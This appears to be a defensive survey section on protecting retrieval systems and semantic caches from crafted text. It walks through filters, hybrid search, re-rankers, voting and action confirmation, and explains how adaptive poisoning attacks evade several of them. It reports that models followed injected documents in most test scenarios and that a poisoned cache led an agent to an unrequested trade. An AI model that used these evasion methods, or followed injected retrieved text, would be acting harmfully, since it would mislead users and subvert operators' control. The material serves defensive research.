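To attack a shared collection or cache, someone other than the operator has to add text to it. An operator who controls who can add text doesn't have to keep the model secret or recognise crafted text. If outsiders must be able to add text, further checks can make their attacks harder, and limiting what a similarity score can trigger reduces the harm from attacks that succeed.

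### Control over what enters

A company that searches only its own manuals can accept files only from its documentation team. An outsider then cannot add a crafted passage, even with the embedding model's exact weights. But the company gives up anything outsiders would have contributed, such as support tickets, and someone has to approve each file.

A system that needs outside contributions can still limit how many each person makes. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic attacks on MiniLM, a single passage succeeded about a third as often as ten did. A limit of one passage per account would cut the success rate by about two-thirds, provided the attacker can't open more accounts.

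Some attacks need many passages. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a method for crafting fluent passages that reached the top ten results for 79.3% of queries in a collection of five million documents. It used about 3,450 crafted passages, or 0.069% of the collection. Limiting the number of passages does little to protect a query whose exact wording the attacker knows, because a single GASLITE passage can rank first.

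Operators can also record each passage's provenance (its source, account and date) next to its vector, so that the search can exclude some sources for some questions. For example, an assistant could answer questions about refunds from company policy alone and ignore customers' tickets. But the record only shows who submitted a text, so a report that an employee uploads from the web gets the same status as an internal document.

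For semantic caches, Zhang and colleagues evaluate a separate cache for each user. The system stores a user identifier $u_i$ with every entry, and a prompt $p$ from user $u$ matches the entry for an earlier prompt $p_i$ only if

$$u_i = u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{sim}(f(p), f(p_i)) \ge \tau$$

An attacker's entry carries the attacker's identifier, so another customer's question can't match it, however close the vectors are. This prevents cross-user collisions even if the attacker gets better at finding adversarial text.

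Giving each customer a separate cache reduces the number of cache hits. If 1,000 customers each ask once how to cancel an order, a shared cache calls the language model once and answers the other 999 customers from storage. With separate caches, the model has to answer all 1,000, and the operator stores 1,000 nearly identical entries. Zhang and colleagues expect higher costs and longer waits but don't measure them. The number of hits lost depends on how often customers repeat each other's questions rather than their own.

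An operator can avoid part of this loss by keeping a shared cache of staff-approved answers that customers can use but not add to. Even with separate caches, an attacker's text can still enter a user's cache if the software inserts outside text, such as an email, into the user's prompt before computing the vector.

### Filtering by perplexity and vector length

Crafted text often has unusual statistics, which an operator can check before storing it. A perplexity filter uses a small language model, such as GPT-2, to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

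$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40 to three tokens, their perplexity is 20. GASLITE's triggers tend to have much higher perplexity because their words rarely follow one another in ordinary text.

Ben-Tov and Sharif set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so that the filter discarded none of them. In their test on E5, it caught standard GASLITE passages. They then adapted the attack to the filter in three ways. One version adds a perplexity penalty to the search, which now maximises

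$$\bar{q}\cdot f(p) - \alpha \log \mathrm{PPL}(p)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version considers only tokens that GPT-2 ranks among the likeliest 1%. The simplest shortens the trigger from 100 tokens to ten. All three kept most of their success after filtering.

Shortening the trigger helps the attacker because perplexity averages over the whole passage. Suppose the attacker's message has 30 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and the language model gives every trigger token a probability of 1/5,000. The whole passage then has a perplexity of about 1,400 with 100 trigger tokens and about 80 with ten.

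*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives typical values of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, so a threshold low enough to reject the shorter version would also reject some manuals. A short burst of odd words would stand out more if each fragment were checked separately. An earlier defence, RAGuard, does this, but Thornton notes that it has limited success on technical collections.

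Song and colleagues calculated how much genuine text a filter would discard if its threshold caught 90% of collisions. On suggested chat replies, the filter would discard 5.2% of genuine text when the attacker ignored it and 93.8% when the attacker built collisions to read naturally. But natural-sounding collisions were less effective against a chat model that compares vectors, ranking first 86.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% for unconstrained ones.

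Low perplexity doesn't guarantee readable text either. Another method from Song and colleagues fills part of the collision with very common English words, to which a language model assigns high probability even when they make no sense together.

A vector-length filter is useful for models that score by dot product, because a long vector can raise a passage's score. The filter rejects any passage whose vector is longer than the longest genuine one. Without a defence, ten standard GASLITE passages reached the top ten for 99.9% of topic queries on Contriever-MS. The filter caught such passages, but when Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty for long vectors to the attack's search, the attack succeeded for 9.6% of queries with the filter in place.

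The researchers expect that attackers could improve on that figure, but the attack was much less successful when they kept its vectors shorter than 2, near the top of the range for genuine vectors. The filter cannot detect attacks on MiniLM, because MiniLM gives every vector a length of 1.

Both filters stopped the standard attack, so a test with that attack alone would have made them look equally good. When the attacker knew about the filters and adapted the attack to them, the perplexity filter lost most of its effectiveness, while the length filter kept most of its own. An operator can't tell which kind of filter they have without running an adapted attack.

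Thornton also tested a filter that scores each document by the share of its retrievals that come from sensitive queries, such as questions about disabling a login check. A document retrieved by nine sensitive queries and one harmless query scores 0.9.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, this filter caught 16.7% of the attack documents on an archive of security questions and raised about seven alerts a day. On Wikipedia articles, it caught 66.7% and raised about ten alerts a day. It can flag a document only after the system has retrieved it, and a genuine page about disabling login checks may well have the same pattern.

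### Lexical search beside vectors

An operator can score each passage with a second method instead of filtering out odd text. The attacker then needs a text that scores well on both, and far fewer texts do. A common second method is lexical search, usually with the BM25 formula, which counts the query's words in each passage and gives rare words more weight. Many companies already combine lexical and vector search (hybrid search) to improve their results.

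Thornton rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query, then combines the vector score $\hat{v}$ with the BM25 score $\hat{b}$:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\hat{v} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. A crafted passage has the highest vector score, 1.0, but shares few words with the query and gets 0.4 for BM25, so its total is 0.82. A genuine passage with 0.9 on both scores totals 0.90 and ranks higher. If the attacker works all the query's words into the crafted passage and raises its BM25 score to 1.0, its total rises to 1.0 and it ranks first.

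Thornton tested 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Each attack inserted two documents, one mostly ordinary and one with harmful instructions, and counted as successful only if both reached the top five. He then optimised 25 more attacks for vectors and BM25 together. The table gives the success rates as percentages. The last column counts only the joint attacks whose documents also appeared for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

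| Weight of the vector score | Optimised for vectors only | Optimised for both | Optimised for both and rarely retrieved otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no BM25) | 38 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 44 |

Thornton describes hybrid search as partly circumvented, with a success rate of 20% to 44%. That rate applies to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. The relevant figure is 100% for an operator who wants to keep crafted documents away from the language model.

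The 0% also calls for caution, because the document with the instructions may still have got through alone. At least one of the two documents reached the top five in 72% of attacks on pure vector search, and Thornton doesn't report the equivalent figure for hybrid search.

The joint attacks also competed with far fewer documents, because Thornton ran them on a sample of 2,000. He doesn't report how the vector-only attacks did on that sample, so the smaller collection could account for part of the jump from 0% to 100%. A separate test on 2,000 Wikipedia articles suggests that it might, because attacks optimised for vectors alone placed both documents in the top five every time, with or without BM25.

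Thornton recommends giving vectors at most half the weight, but his results provide little support for this. A weight of 0.7 also stopped every vector-only attack on the full collection, and the joint attacks in the last column succeeded least often at that weight. He didn't measure how the weighting affects ordinary queries.

Hybrid search could help an attacker who copies the query into the passage, because the copy contains every word that BM25 matches on. Thornton added keywords to crafted documents and every attempt failed, but the keywords made up at most 15% of the text. Operators should test copied queries before relying on hybrid search.

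### Re-rankers

A re-ranker reads the query and the passage together, so it can compare each word of one with each word of the other. It has to run once for every query-passage pair, so systems use it only on the best few dozen results of a faster search. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes the resulting chain: the retriever selects candidates, the re-ranker reorders them, and the language model bases its answer on some of those at the top. To affect the answer, a crafted passage has to get through all three steps.

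In *SilentRetrieval*, a re-ranker lowered the share of queries with a crafted passage in the top results from 84.6% to 73.2%. Adding lexical search lowered it only to 67.3%, and the extra steps took 100 to 200 milliseconds per query.

A re-ranker scores how well a passage answers the question, not whether the answer is true, so it should give a low score to gibberish that merely has the right vector but can give a high score to a fluent false answer. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. A language model first writes a factual-sounding passage that leads to the attacker's answer. The attacker then optimises the text for both the retriever and a re-ranker, and makes each part of the document make sense on its own in case the system splits it.

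The attacker doesn't need the operator's re-ranker for this. A public one trained on MSMARCO worked well enough, because the attack transferred well between re-rankers of the same general design. Re-ranking restricts what an attacker can write, but this hinders someone spreading a false answer less than someone inserting an unrelated advertisement.

Other methods reorder results by looking for signs of manipulation. *GRADA* (2025) compares the retrieved passages with one another and lowers the rank of any passage that closely resembles the query but not the other results. An attacker could try to avoid this by inserting several crafted passages that resemble each other.

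Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, test how stable a passage's score is. They create several random variants of each comparison, for example by masking some of the passage's tokens. For each variant $r$ of $R$, they compute the gradient $g_r$ of the similarity with respect to a small part of the model's weights. The main measure of agreement between the gradients is

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\left\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \|g_r\|^2}}$$

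leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two identical gradients give a value of 1. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.71. The method subtracts a penalty of $-\log \mathrm{Rep}$ from the passage's score, which is 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. It adds a related penalty for outliers and applies both more strongly to high-scoring passages.

The idea is that a crafted passage often gets its score from a few fragile features, which some of the variants remove. On Natural Questions and MSMARCO, ProGRank reduced the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top 50 to around 30%. Yin and colleagues also report that the method helps against attacks adapted to it, but they don't claim that all crafted passages are unstable.

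The method suits local deployment because the operator has the weights needed to compute the gradients, though it also works with a substitute model. It takes a lot of computation for a small model, since five variants of each of 50 candidates require 250 gradient computations per query.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) instead splits the documents into parts or masks some of their text, so that a crafted string no longer works as a unit. The tests include a version of HotFlip that scatters its tokens throughout the document, as an attacker might to get around such a defence.

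### Several unlike embedding models

An operator can also require two embedding models to agree. A semantic cache would then return a stored answer only if both models' similarity scores exceeded their thresholds, and a search would accept only passages near the top of both rankings. If the system instead merges the rankings and takes the best passages from either, an attacker has to fool only one model, and the second model gives them another chance.

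The models should have different base models and tokenisers. Song and colleagues built collisions against a paraphrase detector based on BERT. Depending on the method, between 34.0% and 64.5% of them also worked on another BERT detector trained with a different random seed, but none worked on one based on RoBERTa. These detectors read both texts together, so the result applies only indirectly to embedding models.

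Attacks rarely transferred between embedding models in Li and colleagues' large collections but often did in Zhang and colleagues' cache tests. MiniLM and e5-small-v2 would be a poor pair for a cache, since more than half of the attacks crafted on either worked on the other.

These figures all come from text optimised for a single model. An attacker who knows both models can add their similarity scores and search for text that scores well on the sum, much as Liu and colleagues do with text classifiers. The text has to work with both tokenisers, which makes the search harder but not impossible. An operator should therefore run a joint attack before assuming that the low transfer rates apply.

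Requiring both models to agree also rejects some genuine matches. If each model accepts 90% of the question pairs that should match and their errors are independent, both accept only 81%. In a cache, the rejected questions go to the language model. The operator also has to compute and store two vectors for every text.

### Adversarial training

Unlike the defences above, adversarial training changes the embedding model itself. It adds crafted texts to the training data so that the model learns to place them far from the queries they target. Song and colleagues suggested this for collisions in 2020 but left it to future work because of the computation required. Developers would have to search for new collisions throughout training, since old ones may stop working as the model changes.

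The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on up to 102 million pairs of texts. At one minute per search, a single graphics card would need about 195 years to craft a collision for every pair, or 71 days for every thousandth pair. Using a faster but weaker attack would save time, but the model might learn to resist only weak attacks.

Earlier research often found that adversarial training made models worse at ordinary tasks, but Shi and colleagues write that Gemini became harder to attack without a noticeable loss elsewhere. Gemini isn't an embedding model, so a team that retrains one would have to measure both the added protection and any loss on ordinary tasks.

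Ben-Tov and Sharif also suggest training models to spread their vectors more evenly. Li and colleagues tried this but didn't test the models' resistance to crafted passages.

### One vote per passage

A crafted passage that gets retrieved does less harm if it has little influence on the answer. When a language model reads all the retrieved passages together, one crafted passage can be enough to change the answer. In a test in *GRADA*, a single crafted passage produced the attacker's answer 54.3% of the time, averaged over three datasets.

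The system can instead ask the language model to answer from each passage separately, then return the most common answer. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, of which eight support the correct answer and two support a wrong one. If an attacker replaces two of the eight with passages that support the wrong answer, the correct answer still wins by six votes to four. If the attacker replaces three, the vote is tied at five each.

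In general, if the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the result is safe against $r$ replaced passages when

$$a - r > b + r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

This is a certified defence, meaning that there is a proven limit on what the attacker can do. The limit holds whatever text the attacker writes, because each passage gets only one vote, however well it is optimised. The limit also covers inserted passages. Each one that enters the top ten pushes out one other passage, which in the worst case supported the correct answer.

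The proof doesn't limit how many of the ten places the attacker takes, and the usual success rates don't measure this. An attacker who knows the query can write several passages for it. Provenance helps because the system can use it to give one vote per account instead of one per passage, so ten tickets from one person count once.

The guarantee also requires many passages that agree, but questions about a small company's products often have only one relevant document. If only one of the ten passages answers the question, a single crafted passage produces a tie.

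On ordinary queries, voting requires ten calls to the language model instead of one, plus a way to recognise that two differently worded answers agree. Using an embedding model for that comparison would give the attacker another similarity score to manipulate. Voting also works badly when the answer depends on combining passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither passage alone is enough to answer where the film's director was born.

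*SilentRetrieval* also tests a defence that generates answers from separate passages and takes a majority vote. Simple filters alone were not enough against its attack. Combining defences at the retrieval and answering stages gave the strongest protection.

### Limits on what a score can trigger

Crafted text can pass each of these checks, so the operator also has to decide what happens when it does. Leaving that decision to the language model is risky. Thornton put attack documents directly into the context of five language models, testing each in 15 scenarios. By his measure, the attack succeeded in 46.7% of scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. The exact rates are uncertain with so few scenarios, but no model resisted reliably.

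The risk is greatest when a match leads directly to an action. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent, a language model that can use software tools, with a semantic cache that stored both its tool calls and their results. The attack produced a false match in 90.6% of cases. They report that the share of tasks where the agent chose the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and the share of correct answers from 87.0% to 3.2%.

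A high embedding score means that the model placed two texts close together. It is not evidence that the user asked for an action, so a system should never authorise an action on the score alone. The operator of a trading assistant could let the cache store explanations but not orders. The assistant would then have to derive every order from the current customer's request and ask the customer to confirm the share and the amount. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, the customer would have seen the unwanted sell order and could have refused it. With this defence, the cache would save less, and each order would take an extra step.

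The same principle applies to other decisions. Software that finds a likely duplicate can hide it until someone checks, instead of deleting it. If a message resembles a known attack, the software can block its access to sensitive tools without closing the sender's account. These limits don't protect a user who reads and believes false information in an answer.

| Defence | Attack it stops | Cost | Remaining exposure |
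|---|---|---|---|
| Write limits and provenance | Insertion by outsiders | Review work, fewer contributions | Outside text that trusted people add |
| Separate cache per user | Collisions between users | Fewer hits, more storage | Outside text in a user's own prompts |
| Perplexity filter | Long strings of gibberish | Some unusual genuine text | Short or fluent triggers |
| Vector-length filter | Long vectors on dot-product models | Little on ordinary text | Attacks that keep vectors short |
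| Hybrid search | Text optimised only for vectors | A second index | Text optimised for both scores |
| Re-ranker | Much irrelevant text | A model run per candidate | Fluent false answers |
| Agreement between unlike models | Most text optimised for one model | Double the computation, lost matches | Text optimised for both models |
| Adversarial training | Attacks like those in training | Long searches, possibly worse results | New kinds of attack |
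| Voting | A minority of crafted passages | A language model call per passage | Questions with few sources |
| Confirmation before actions | Actions the user didn't request | An extra step | False information in answers |
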